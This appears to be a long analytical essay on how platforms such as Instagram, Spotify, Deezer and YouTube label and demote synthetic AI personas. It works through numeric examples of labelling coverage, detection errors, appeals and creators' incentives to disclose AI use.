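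The advertising audit found almost no disclosure, although some of the flagged files may have involved only minor uses of AI or none at all. Even if nine in ten flags were wrong, only 2 of the remaining 338 or so files (0.6%) would have disclosed AI use. But the audit covered advertisements from 509 brands, most of which do not pretend to be a person.

None of these audits gives the share of synthetic personas with a profile label. The closest evidence is an August 2025 follow-up by AI Forensics, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise. It looked at TikTok accounts that use AI agents to produce their content, and found that creators had labelled 30% of the posts and disclosed AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%.

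The rules have also changed faster than researchers have gathered evidence about them. Instagram began limiting the reach of unlabelled personas three weeks before the September upload test, but that test measured labels on posts, not profiles. The wider enforcement on posts that Hutchinson describes began on 2 December, after all of the audits. Platforms could publish better figures, but Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) gives only the number of labelled items, more than 330 million on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024. Without an estimate of how much AI content had no label, readers cannot work out what share was labelled.

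LeeYouk concludes from Rijsbosch and colleagues' findings that a missing label does not rule out the use of AI. The probability formula supports this conclusion. In a niche where half the accounts are human, an unlabelled account would be 60% likely to be human at 33% coverage and 72% likely at 61% coverage.

### Can partial labelling do more harm than good?

The Fstoppers article *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* criticised Instagram's original profile label. The headline's claim would be true if the label made unlabelled personas so much more believable that this outweighed its effect on labelled ones.

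Pawelczyk's results allow a rough estimate of the share of AI pictures a platform must label for labels to reduce deception overall. A label lowered belief in an AI picture by 0.091, and labels on other pictures raised belief in an unlabelled AI picture by perhaps 0.011. If a platform labels a share *q* of its AI pictures, average belief in them changes by −0.091*q* + 0.011(1 − *q*), which is negative when *q* is above about 11%. The threshold is about 17% with the larger spillover of 0.019, which also includes real photographs.

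Most of the audits found coverage well above both thresholds, so partial labelling probably does more good than harm. Instagram's 14% in March 2026 falls between the two thresholds, and coverage could easily have been below both for an optional profile label that few deceptive accounts adopted. But Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled half of the AI pictures, and the spillover would probably be smaller on a platform where people rarely saw a label, so very low coverage may do little good or harm.

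The spillover matters more if labels are weak. In the earlier example, 60% of viewers believed in an unlabelled persona, and labelling half of the personas cut the average number of people deceived by each from 600,000 to 480,000. If missing labels raised the 60% to 62%, the average would be 490,000, so labelling would still prevent 110,000 deceptions per persona. But if a label corrected only 11% of deceived viewers instead of 40%, as the news-photo experiment suggested, labelling would prevent about 33,000 deceptions per persona without the spillover and 23,000 with it.

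The 2-point increase comes from people who saw only three labels in about ten minutes. Meta counted more than a trillion displays of its AI label on Instagram in those 29 days of 2024, so regular users have had far more chances to learn what a missing label might mean. They may have come to trust unlabelled accounts more, or they may have seen enough unlabelled fakes to stop expecting every fake to carry a label.

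*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok, and no strong link between labels and a post's position in search results. Unlabelled posts might attract more engagement if viewers took them for real and strongly preferred them for that reason. The findings are weak evidence against a large advantage for unlabelled posts, because the creators who chose to label may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

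## Does demotion reduce deception?

If labels correct only a small share of deceived viewers, a platform might do more good by keeping synthetic personas away from viewers. The example in the first section assumed that demotion cuts a persona's reach by 70%. Whatever the true figure, the number of views, the number of people deceived and the effects on them may fall by very different amounts.

Suppose an invented doctor has 100,000 followers, who each watch ten videos a month, and also reaches a million strangers, who each watch one recommended video. One in 100 followers buys the doctor's supplements that month, compared with one in 10,000 strangers. If the platform stops recommending the account, the monthly figures (all invented) change like this:

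| Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| People reached | 1,100,000 | 100,000 | 91% |
| Buyers | 1,100 | 1,000 | 9% |

If followers and strangers are equally likely to believe the doctor is human, the number of people deceived also falls by 91%. But the operator still makes nearly all the sales. Sales would fall further over time, because recommendations also bring in new followers. If 5% of followers left each month and nobody replaced them, about half would be gone after 13 months.

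### What platforms have reported

Deezer has published the most data on demoting AI material, although its rule applies to tracks, not personas. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, says that the company removed more than 42 million AI-generated tracks from its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer (2025) gave early figures for uploads and streams, which Deezer (2026) updated in January and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) updated again in July:

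| Date | AI share of daily uploads | AI share of all streams | Fraudulent share of AI streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 18% | about 0.5% | up to 70% |
| January 2026 | about 39% | 1 to 3% | up to 85% during 2025 |
| June 2026 | over 50% on peak days | 1 to 3% | up to 85% during 2025 |

Deezer says AI tracks get a small share of streams because it excludes them from recommendations. That is plausible, since The Velvet Sundown reached many Spotify listeners while its songs were appearing in Discover Weekly. But the gap between 50% of uploads and 3% of streams doesn't measure the effect of demotion, because the upload figure covers only new tracks while the stream figure covers the whole catalogue, including decades of famous songs. New tracks by unknown human musicians probably get few streams too. A fairer test would compare their streams with those of new AI tracks, before and after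 the exclusion began.

All three rows of the table date from after the exclusion began, so they don't show how popular AI tracks would have been without it. With the exclusion in place, the AI share of streams at least doubled and may have risen sixfold, while AI uploads grew from about 20,000 to 90,000 a day. The exclusion may have prevented a larger rise. Deezer has also tagged AI tracks since June 2025, so some listeners may have avoided them because of the label.

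Most of the AI streams probably deceived nobody, because they were fake. Someone who generates fake plays to collect royalties does not need a recommendation. If 85% of AI streams were fraudulent and AI tracks made up 3% of all streams, the remaining AI streams would be 0.45% of the total. The same calculation for June 2025, with a fraud rate of 70%, gives 0.15%. Both results are minimums for the stream shares used, because these were the highest fraud rates Deezer reported. Across Deezer's catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent in 2025. In July 2026, Deezer announced it would delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had streamed for at least six months.

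Spotify, Snapchat and Meta do not seem to have published figures on how many views demoted personas have lost. The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles* called exclusion from recommendations "the part of the policy that actually bites", but that was in August, before the first badges appeared. *Snapchat is cracking down on AI slop in Spotlight* (Bell, 2026) reports that, under a July rule, AI-made videos will no longer appear in Snapchat's public recommendations. This rule might be easier to study, but it covers all AI-made videos, so a fall in their total views would not show what happened to personas.

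Meta has published counts for its AI labels but not for demotion. Its wider rule on unlabelled posts is days old, and Harrison Dupré questions whether Meta will enforce it effectively.

LinkedIn has reported a result for AI slop rather than synthetic personas. In July 2026 it introduced a button for reporting posts that seem like slop, and more than a million people used it in the first two weeks. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*, reports that views of what LinkedIn classed as slop were 40% lower than a few weeks earlier.

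The 40% reduction LinkedIn reports is hard to attribute to demotion, however. *LinkedIn says it has reduced AI slop by 40%* (Kitson, 2026) notes that the company scrapped its own AI tool for improving posts when it launched the button. LinkedIn had already changed its algorithm to penalise clichéd, AI-like language, and it has not disclosed how user reports affect a post's reach. People may have posted less slop, or they may have learned to avoid the phrases LinkedIn recognises, in which case some slop would have gone uncounted. A comparison group of users whose feeds LinkedIn had not changed would help to separate a change in ranking from a change in what people post.

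Even a reliable figure for slop would not apply directly to personas. LinkedIn's policy can reduce the reach of a real consultant who posts bland AI-written advice, but it might not affect an invented consultant whose posts are well written.

### What happens to the empty slots

Nobody seems to have published a causal study of whether demoting synthetic personas reduces deception. A platform could run one by removing detected personas from the recommendations of randomly chosen users for several months and leaving other users' feeds unchanged. It could then ask both groups whether particular accounts belong to real people, and whether they believe or have acted on those accounts' claims.

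Randomising users would be better than randomising personas, because when a platform demotes a post, the recommender usually shows something else in its place. The replacement could be a post from a persona that the platform has not detected.

Suppose a niche has 100 human accounts and 100 personas, all with equal reach that comes entirely from recommendations. The platform detects and removes half of the personas. If the other 150 accounts share the empty slots equally, each gains a third more reach, and the 50 undetected personas take up a third of the feed, down from half. If each persona originally deceived 600,000 people, each undetected one now deceives 800,000. The average across all 100 original personas, including those removed, falls to 400,000, rather than the 300,000 it would reach if the slots were not refilled.

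If personas receive a share *s* of recommended views and the platform detects and removes a share *p* of them, their share of views becomes *s*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *sp*). When personas have only 10% of the views, detecting half reduces their share to about 5.3%, so replacement hardly matters. It matters much more in a niche that personas dominate. The effect could also be worse than the formula implies, because recommenders select posts similar to those a user already likes, and the closest substitute for one invented doctor may well be another invented doctor.

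### Evidence from other kinds of content

The best evidence on demotion concerns other kinds of content, so it applies to synthetic personas only by analogy. In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. That December, it reported that US watch time of such content from recommendations of channels viewers did not subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70%. This suggests that the 70% in the first section's example is achievable for recommended views. But if those recommendations had supplied half of a video's total watch time, the total would have fallen by only 35%. YouTube also gave no comparison group, and watch time does not measure what viewers believed.

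Facebook reduces the distribution of groups and websites that repeatedly share misinformation. Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022) found that engagement per post fell significantly after these groups and sites shared two or more false links. This is independent evidence that demotion can reduce engagement with an account, although engagement can also fall because an audience loses interest.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to different feeds and measured their attitudes. In the summer of 2024, X users in the US installed a browser extension that could reorder their "For You" feeds. A language model scored political posts on eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the researchers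 targeted posts with at least four.

After three days with normal feeds, the experiment ran for seven more days. In one part, with 727 people, the extension moved the targeted posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group, which reduced their exposure to those posts by 91.2% compared with the control group. Afterwards, the group rated people from the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06).

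Piccardi and colleagues compare this change to reversing about three years of growing hostility between the parties, which is a lot for one week. Still, it is small on the scale, given that nine tenths of the exposure was removed. Participants had spent years forming opinions about the other party, and a week of calmer posts could not undo that. People who have followed an invented doctor for months may likewise keep believing the doctor's advice after the videos stop appearing.

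In a parallel experiment with 529 other people, the researchers increased the treatment group's exposure by 23.1%, and warmth fell by 2.48 degrees. So removing nearly all of the targeted posts changed feelings about as much as adding roughly a quarter more. The intervals are too wide to rule out an effect proportional to exposure, and the two changes were not exact opposites because the added posts came from other participants' feeds. But the results give no reason to assume that a 70% cut in views leads to a 70% change in belief.

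Some effects also seemed to fade quickly. With fewer hostile posts, participants reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on 100-point scales while using the feed, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues also cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, which changed how much people saw from like-minded sources or put feeds in chronological order. Those experiments found no effect on polarization. Their changes were less targeted than removing hostile posts, which may explain why the results differed.

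Deception by a persona should depend on exposure more directly than political hostility does. "Dr. Marlon Campbell" can fool only people who come across him somehow, whereas people can dislike the other party without seeing any hostile posts. Preventing exposure therefore prevents deception among people who have never encountered the persona. The analogy with X is more useful for people who already know the persona, and for the harder question of whether seeing it less changes what they do.

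### What a recommendation limit leaves untouched

Demotion often comes after a persona has found its audience. Suppose a video gets half of its eventual views on the first day and half of the remaining views on each day after that. After three days, it has had 87.5% of them, so a 70% cut from then on would prevent only about 9% of the total. Limiting the whole account would also reduce the reach of later videos, but would not reverse the first one's effect. Spotify's decision to start with the largest artists has a similar drawback, because it lets a persona build a following first.

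A demoted persona also stays visible to its followers and in search. Deezer plans to add a setting by the end of 2026 that hides AI-generated tracks, albums and their artists from search results. Wendel explains that users must turn this on themselves, so it will mostly protect people who already want to avoid AI music.

A post can also reach strangers without the recommender if a follower sends it to a relative or another account reposts it. If the platform limits only the original account, a copy on a new account starts without the penalty. An operator can also pay to advertise a video to people who do not follow the account. Instagram's profile rule limits only recommendations, so a separate check would have to catch such advertisements.

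Direct messages may be the most serious gap, because some personas need very few victims. A romance scam might use an invented veteran, a type of figure Harrison Dupré lists among the AI slop on Meta's platforms. Suppose the veteran's videos reach 100,000 people and five victims eventually send $10,000 each. If all five found the account through recommendations and a 70% demotion affected everyone equally, the expected number of victims would fall to 1.5.

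But the operator can also look for lonely or bereaved people and write to them first. If four of the five victims came from these messages, the same demotion, which cuts the videos' reach by 70%, would reduce the expected number of victims from 5 to 4.3 and the total loss from $50,000 to $43,000, a drop of only 14%. Demotion would also do little for a victim who was already exchanging private messages with the veteran when it began.

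The choice of targets can also matter for health products. A video about curing kidney stones might reach millions of people who don't have them, but the operator needs only the few who do, and they may search for a remedy or join a patient group. If demotion mainly removed casual viewers, views could fall sharply while sales and harm hardly changed. But if patients depended on recommendations to find the video, demotion would protect them too. Data on who stopped seeing the account would therefore be more useful than its total views.

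Demotion on one platform doesn't apply on others. An operator who loses reach on Instagram can post the same videos on TikTok, and people can bring what they found on one service to another. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Those tracks stay in the playlists even if Deezer removes them from its recommendations.

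In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no such music in their playlists. Many people probably have AI tracks without knowing it, but the two percentages come from different groups, so they do not show how many new Deezer users were mistaken. Someone with thousands of saved songs could also easily have one AI track, and an AI track does not necessarily come from a synthetic persona.

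### What the remaining viewers learn

Silent demotion gives followers no reason to doubt a persona. When Instagram detects an unlabelled persona, it notifies the account but not its viewers. Unless the operator then adds the label, followers see the same face and invented medical degree as before. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74.2% of participants across all groups said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience on X. Viewers are even less likely to work out that an account missing from their feed was synthetic.

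Demotion doesn't tell people who have already seen a persona that it is synthetic. The relative who believed "Dr. John Valentine" about the foot bath would not learn that he was an AI avatar just because his videos disappeared from the feed. A label could at least inform people who see the account again.

One possible advantage of demoting personas without labeling anyone is that viewers cannot treat the absence of a label as a sign of authenticity. But once people know that a platform keeps personas out of recommendations, they may start to trust whatever it does recommend. A Spotify listener who knows the rule could reasonably take an unfamiliar singer's place in Discover Weekly as some evidence that the singer is human. An undetected persona would then gain credibility as well as reach from the recommendation.

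## What does demotion do to creators?

When a platform stops recommending an account, the person running it loses part of their audience, and competing creators may gain some of it. This seems fair when the account belongs to a fake doctor, but it is harder to defend when a creator has been open that their character is virtual, or when the platform has mistaken a real person for a synthetic one.

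### Operators who deceive

TechRepublic points out that a profile that loses its recommendations stays up but will probably gain followers much more slowly. This hurts an operator who is still building an audience with one persona more than an operator who runs many. Net Influencer mentions a WIRED investigation that found more than two dozen apparently AI-generated men promoting a dating app called Goose, some of whom reportedly solicited sign-ups by direct message. If one operator ran 25 such accounts with equal audiences, demoting one would reduce the operator's total reach by at most 4%. A human creator usually has one main account and can't replace a face as easily as the operator can.

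Losing advertising income may matter even less to some operators. In July 2026 YouTube renamed its "inauthentic content" policy "Generic or Repetitive Content". According to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026), the guidance now names AI personas that pose as human experts and give advice on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics. Channels cannot earn money from such videos through YouTube, which says this was already its rule. The policy would cover "Dr. John Valentine". But an operator who uses an invented doctor to sell supplements makes money from the sales, which can continue as long as people see the videos.

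### Open creators of virtual characters

Instagram's rule does little harm to creators who label their profiles, because Instagram can still recommend them. Spotify stops recommending synthetic personas even if their creators disclose. If Spotify badged the persona Xania Monet, Telisha Jones, who writes the lyrics, would lose those recommendations. Jones could make the same songs without breaking the persona rule if she showed her own face instead of Monet's. She could possibly also turn Monet into a cartoon, since the badge covers only photorealistic people. Disclosure is also hard to undo, because artists can't switch off a badge they applied themselves and have to contact Spotify.

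Some characters don't fit neatly into Spotify's categories. The musician Imogen Heap consented to an AI clone of her voice, which has a Spotify profile called ai.mogen. In *Spotify Verified by Spotify badge in 2026 excludes AI artists*, Wieduwilt objects that ai.mogen has no check mark while another act, angelbaby, does, and concludes that Spotify's reviewers apply the AI rule inconsistently. But ai.mogen may lack a check mark because it had only 8,529 monthly listeners, and Spotify's documentation gives 10,000 as a filter for deciding whom to review. A missing check mark does not by itself remove an artist from recommendations.

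### Human creators caught by enforcement

The best-known complaints come from "faceless" YouTubers, who make explainers or ambient videos without appearing on screen. In January 2026 YouTube terminated 16 channels for mass-produced content. Together they had 35 million subscribers and earned an estimated $10 million a year. The Next Web's *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* reports that the changes that followed also hurt people who had never used AI. Doctor NOS, a creator with 1.7 million subscribers, told The Hollywood Reporter that most people making similar faceless videos were "getting demonetised". Some creators have hired on-camera hosts through the freelance sites Fiverr and Upwork.

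The evidence is weaker for demotion than for termination and lost income, which these cases also involve. The Next Web asserts that YouTube's algorithm now favours human faces, but does not compare similar videos with and without them. YouTube says that an AI label does not reduce a video's audience, but this does not address the complaint, because these creators make their videos without AI.

YouTube applies this policy to whole channels, so a mistake can be expensive. According to The Next Web, one pattern across a creator's last 30 uploads can end payments for every video on the channel. If a channel has 300 videos that each earn $10 a month, a wrong decision about the channel costs the creator $3,000 a month, compared with $10 for a wrong decision about one video.

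Looking at 30 videos together protects creators from random errors, since a detector that randomly misjudged one human video in 50 would almost never misjudge ten out of 30. But a faceless channel's videos tend to share the same voiceover and format. A detector confused by that format will probably misjudge most of them.

Mislabeling has been a problem for creators who show their faces but use AI tools. In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" on photographs because editing tools in Photoshop had left AI markers in the files. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* describes this happening even when 99% or more of the image was untouched. Meta changed the wording that July. A similar mistake today could reduce a photographer's reach, because Instagram now limits realistic AI posts that lack a label. Instagram exempts minor edits, and Sunnetci (2026)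 reports in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* that the platform has begun to warn creators before they publish a file that contains AI signals, so honest creators can deal with the problem before they lose views.

### How a small error rate catches many people

Even an accurate detector can flag a lot of humans when most accounts are human. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 2% of them synthetic, and a detector that catches 95% of the synthetic accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones:

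| Accounts (illustration) | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| Human | 980,000 | 19,600 | 960,400 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 38,600 | 961,400 |

The detector correctly classifies about 98% of all accounts, but 51% of the accounts it flags belong to real people, so a platform that demoted every flagged account would demote more real people than synthetic personas.

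Cutting the rate of wrong flags helps much more than catching the last few personas. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of humans, it would flag 980 of them, about 5% of all flagged accounts. Checking accounts in a niche where personas are common also helps. Among 1,000 supplement sellers, half of them synthetic, the original detector would flag 475 personas and 10 humans.

A platform can also have people review the flagged accounts. If reviewers cleared 90% of the flagged humans and confirmed 90% of the flagged personas, 1,960 humans and 17,100 personas would still be demoted, so about one in ten demoted accounts would be human. The share of personas caught would fall from 95% to 85.5%, and reviewers would have to examine 38,600 accounts. That workload helps explain why Spotify begins with artists above an audience threshold, which it says keeps the pool of profiles "manageable".

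Neither Instagram nor Spotify seems to have published its rate of false positives, so the real rate could be much higher or lower than these examples suggest. In the October statement that Stereogum quotes, Spotify says AI detection "has limitations" and will get harder as generative AI improves. To identify slop and spam, it therefore combines detection tools with upload patterns, metadata and listener behaviour. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, says the data on listener behaviour includes how often people skip a track. Skips could help to catch spam, but people also skip songs by humans when they find them dull.

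### Wrong labels and wrong demotions

Being wrongly demoted usually costs a creator more money than being wrongly labelled. For example, suppose a human singer earns $1,000 a month in proportion to her plays, and 60% of those plays come from recommendations. She would lose $600 a month if she were no longer recommended. If a label reduced her plays by 7.5%, roughly the fall in likes that researchers found on TikTok, she would lose $75 a month. Over a three-month appeal, she would lose $1,800 from the demotion or $225 from the label.

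The $75 is probably too low for a label that tells fans a singer does not exist, because the TikTok creators had disclosed only that they used AI. If the singer is real, a "Likely AI Persona" badge could lose her concert bookings or make friends doubt her. Everyone who visits her profile can see the badge, while only she and the platform may know about a demotion. But she will notice a wrong label quickly, and her fans can protest.

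A wrong label also matters less if the creator can easily remove it. YouTube began adding labels automatically in May 2026, and creators can correct most of them in YouTube Studio, its channel management tool. They can't change the label if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools or if standardised metadata identifies it as fully AI-generated. This is convenient for honest creators, but dishonest ones can also use it to remove accurate labels.

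On Spotify, the singer would lose her recommendations when she got the badge, and with these numbers her income would fall to about $370. On Instagram, she could regain her recommendations by adding the "AI-generated profile" label. The label would be false, but an appeal might take longer and fail, so some people who need the income may be tempted to use it. If they did, the rule would cause the kind of deception it was meant to reduce, and Instagram's count of labelled personas would include real people.

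### Do human competitors gain?

Human creators could gain views from recommendations when a platform demotes personas, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Houghton presents Spotify's exclusion of personas as a way to protect emerging musicians' exposure, but gives no figures for their gains.

In the example with 1,000,000 accounts, suppose every account has equal reach, all of it from recommendations. If the platform demotes everything the detector flags and shares the empty slots equally, each remaining account gains about 4% in reach, including the 1,000 undetected personas. Human creators as a group gain only 1.9%, because 19,600 of them lose all their reach. The other 960,400 might not notice their increase. The gain for humans would be much larger in a niche where personas were half of the accounts.

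Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* explains that music subscription services pay for every stream from a shared pool of royalties, so streams of AI tracks reduce the payments to everyone else. Demotion returns some of that money to human artists only if people listen to them instead, while demonetisation returns it even if people keep playing the AI tracks.

In December 2026, YouTube chose to demonetise fully AI-generated tracks by excluding them from its music subscription payouts. Diab (2026), who runs YouTube's recorded music business development, wrote in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that this "keeps more of what fans pay going to human artists". The tracks can still earn advertising money. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'*, reports that Diab also told the Financial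 Times that the financial effect on artists had not been significant so far.

The effect might be small because AI tracks get at most about 3% of streams on Deezer. If a service had been paying royalties on all those streams and stopped, human artists' income would rise by an average of 3/97, or 3.1%. A musician who made $500 a month would get about $15 more. If the service already withheld payment for fraudulent streams, and these were 85% of the AI total, the gain would be about $2.

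### What creators notice when nobody tells them

Most research on how creators experience demotion is about shadowbanning, which means reducing a user's visibility without notice. Platforms do this when they expect people to evade an open sanction, according to *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023). Instagram's profile rule and Spotify's badge rule both include a notice, so neither is a shadowban if it works as described. But a creator who loses views for some other reason may still suspect a shadowban.

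Creators mostly have to infer a shadowban from their own numbers. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Nicholas of people who believed they had been shadowbanned. The most common sign was a drop in engagement, which 44% relied on, while 42% had checked whether a second account could see their posts. In interview studies, creators also treated a gap in views between two similar posts as proof. This is weak evidence because views vary a great deal without any penalty. Checking from a second account is a better test when a post has vanished from search, but it can't easily show that a platform is recommending the post less often.

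Researchers outside the platforms have similar trouble. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) used view counts to look for altered visibility on Twitter, now X. It found evidence consistent with shadowbanning but could not establish that the recommendation algorithm was the cause.

Many of the reports come from people who already feel that platforms treat them unfairly. TikTok creators have inferred that the platform buries posts about marginalised identities or unpopular politics. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes Black creators who see their content as suppressed and worry about losing income. These studies are good evidence of what creators experience, but not of how often a platform demotes each group. Measuring that would require comparing similar posts or, better, using the platform's own records.

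Creators who suspect a shadowban change what they post to test or avoid it. Some use "algospeak", coded words meant to get past moderation, and others start again with a new account or leave the platform. The faceless YouTubers who hire hosts are similarly changing their videos to suit what they believe the algorithm promotes.

Ordinary users may not react at all. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filtering changed the visibility of offensive content without changing how people behaved. The paper also cites a Facebook study in which removing comments and notifying the commenters made them less likely to post similar ones, while silent filtering had no significant effect.

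On Facebook, removal came with a notice, so the study can't show which one worked. The results needn't contradict the research on creators, because people who earn a living from views check them constantly, while someone who leaves a rude comment may never learn how many neighbours saw it. Persona operators probably watch their numbers closely too, so silent demotion may prompt evasion without telling an honest operator what to fix.

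### Reasons and appeals

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that hosts users' content must give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it demotes a post, or otherwise restricts its visibility, because the post is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The same duty applies when the service stops payments or suspends an account. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule that the content broke, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. Deceptive, high-volume commercial content is exempt, so a large spam network might receive no explanation.

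Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform cannot leave them entirely to software. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute body under Article 21, but its decision does not bind the platform.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, won a case about these duties in the Amsterdam District Court in July 2024. X had made his account harder to find after he shared an article criticising an EU proposal on child sexual abuse material. The court held that X had breached Article 17 by failing to give him a proper explanation. It also found that X had breached Article 12, which entitles users to a way to contact the platform that doesn't rely only on automated tools.

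Instagram's rule fits Article 17 well, since it demotes a profile for breaking a labelling requirement. It is less clear whether the article covers Spotify, because a persona that discloses has broken no rule, and Spotify could argue that leaving it out of playlists is an ordinary programming choice. Many artists also supply their music through distributors, which may make it harder to determine whose content Spotify is hosting. Creators outside the EU probably can't rely on the Act, so it may not help Telisha Jones in Mississippi.

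The biggest difference between Instagram's and Spotify's own appeal routes is that a creator on Instagram can regain recommendations without winning an appeal, by adding the label. Confirming Spotify's badge does not restore recommendations, so artists there depend much more on the appeal. At launch, Spotify had not said whether winning an appeal would restore them.

Pole-dancing creators' criticism of Instagram's Account Status tool suggests that a notice and an appeal button may not be enough. Carolina Are surveyed 100 of these creators for *'Sexy jail' and performative transparency* (2026). The tool has spared them some guessing since 2023, but Are concludes that it is "merely performative" and adds to creators' work, according to the LSE summary. Pole-dancing creators have often clashed with Instagram over its rules on sexual content, so the sample may not represent other users. A fashion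 model whom Instagram mistakes for a synthetic persona would still have to use the same tool.

Human review should make an appeal more useful if the reviewer has better evidence than the detector had. YouTube says that a person reviews every appeal against a content decision. To judge a suspected persona, the reviewer would need something like identity documents, a live video call or a record of concerts. Many established musicians could supply these easily, and Spotify says it has already verified more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for. A new singer who records at home and has never played a concert would have a harder time and also depend more on recommendations to find listeners.

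## Will creators disclose if disclosure costs them reach?

A platform has much less detecting to do if the operators of synthetic personas disclose them, but demotion can discourage disclosure. If a platform demotes every persona it knows is synthetic, as Spotify does, an operator who discloses loses reach that one who hides successfully would keep. If it demotes only unlabelled personas, as Instagram does, disclosing protects the operator from demotion. How strong either incentive is depends on how likely the platform is to catch a hidden persona and how much a label puts viewers off.

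### Disclosing or hiding

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built an economic model of this choice. Every creator in the model makes one item, either by hand or with AI. Better items attract more engagement and earn more, and the creator shares the revenue with the platform. A human-made item has quality 1, and an AI-made one has quality *v*, which can be higher or lower than 1. The value of an AI-made item depends on what the creator and the platform do:

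- If the creator discloses the AI, viewers value the item at a fraction *f* of its quality, so it is worth *fv*.
- If the creator conceals the AI and the platform misses it, the item keeps its full value, *v*.
- If the creator conceals the AI and the platform catches it, viewers discount the item by a further factor *k* because the creator hid something. The platform also imposes a penalty *p*, so the item is worth *fkv* − *p*.

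The platform catches a concealer with probability *β*. Disclosure therefore pays when its certain value is at least as high as the average value of hiding:

**fv ≥ β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v**

The platform's commission and the cost of making the item are the same whether or not the creator discloses, so they don't affect the choice. The penalty can be removal, lower ranking, lost payments or action against the account.

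Suppose that *v* = 1, *f* = 0.9, *k* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.2. A creator who discloses AI use gets 0.9. A creator who hides it gets 1 if the platform misses it and 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52 if the platform catches it. Disclosing has the higher expected payoff once *β*, the probability of being caught, exceeds 0.1 / 0.48, or about 0.21.

Wu and colleagues do not consider a platform that also demotes creators who disclose, but their condition extends easily to that case. If every persona the platform identifies keeps only half its reach, disclosing is worth 0.45, and a caught concealer gets 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16. A concealer who escapes detection still gets 1. The condition becomes 0.5*f* ≥ *β*(0.5*fk* − *p*) + (1 − *β*), so disclosing is the better choice only when *β* exceeds 0.55 / 0.84, or about 0.65.

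In the original model, *β* is always above one half, so the first threshold is always met. This is because the model uses the same *β* for recognising AI and human work, and a detector that was right only half the time about both would be no better than chance. But a real platform might catch only 20% of personas and still have a useful detector, provided that it hardly ever flagged a human. Creators would then do better not to disclose, even under the more generous rule.

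The results also depend heavily on *f*. With the other numbers unchanged, these are the detection rates above which disclosure pays:

| Value a persona keeps when labelled (*f*) | Labelled personas keep full reach | Identified personas keep half their reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 82% |

An openly virtual influencer such as Lil Miquela probably belongs near the top of the table, because her fans already know she is virtual. An invented doctor belongs near the bottom, since few people would buy supplements on the advice of a doctor they knew did not exist. Whether the platform demotes labelled personas will strongly affect whether the influencer's creators disclose, but will hardly affect the doctor's creators. So if a platform rewards disclosure, the personas that get labelled will mostly be those that deceive the fewest people.

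In the model, creators with a very low *f* tend to give up AI and make the item by hand. The operator of "Dr. Marlon Campbell" is less likely to do this, because it would mean hiring a real doctor willing to promote the same supplements.

### Waiting to be caught

The example treats the penalty as final, but on Instagram an operator can end it by adding the label. Operators may therefore be tempted to wait until Instagram notices before disclosing. In the example, an operator who was caught ended up 0.38 worse off than one who disclosed from the start (0.9 − 0.52). If the operator adds the label quickly and loses only a tenth of that, disclosing from the start is the better choice only above a detection rate of about 72%, up from 21%. The operator's reputation may not suffer much either, because Instagram notifies the account but not its followers.

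ContentGrip's *Instagram links AI profile disclosure to recommendation reach*, written for marketers, argues that creators should be able to correct their profiles because detectors will sometimes misclassify accounts. Such mistakes are a good reason for a quick appeal, but a weaker reason to immediately restore full reach to a persona that really was concealing that it was synthetic. Instagram could keep the limit in place for, say, three months after a late disclosure, although a human creator who lost an appeal would have to wait too.

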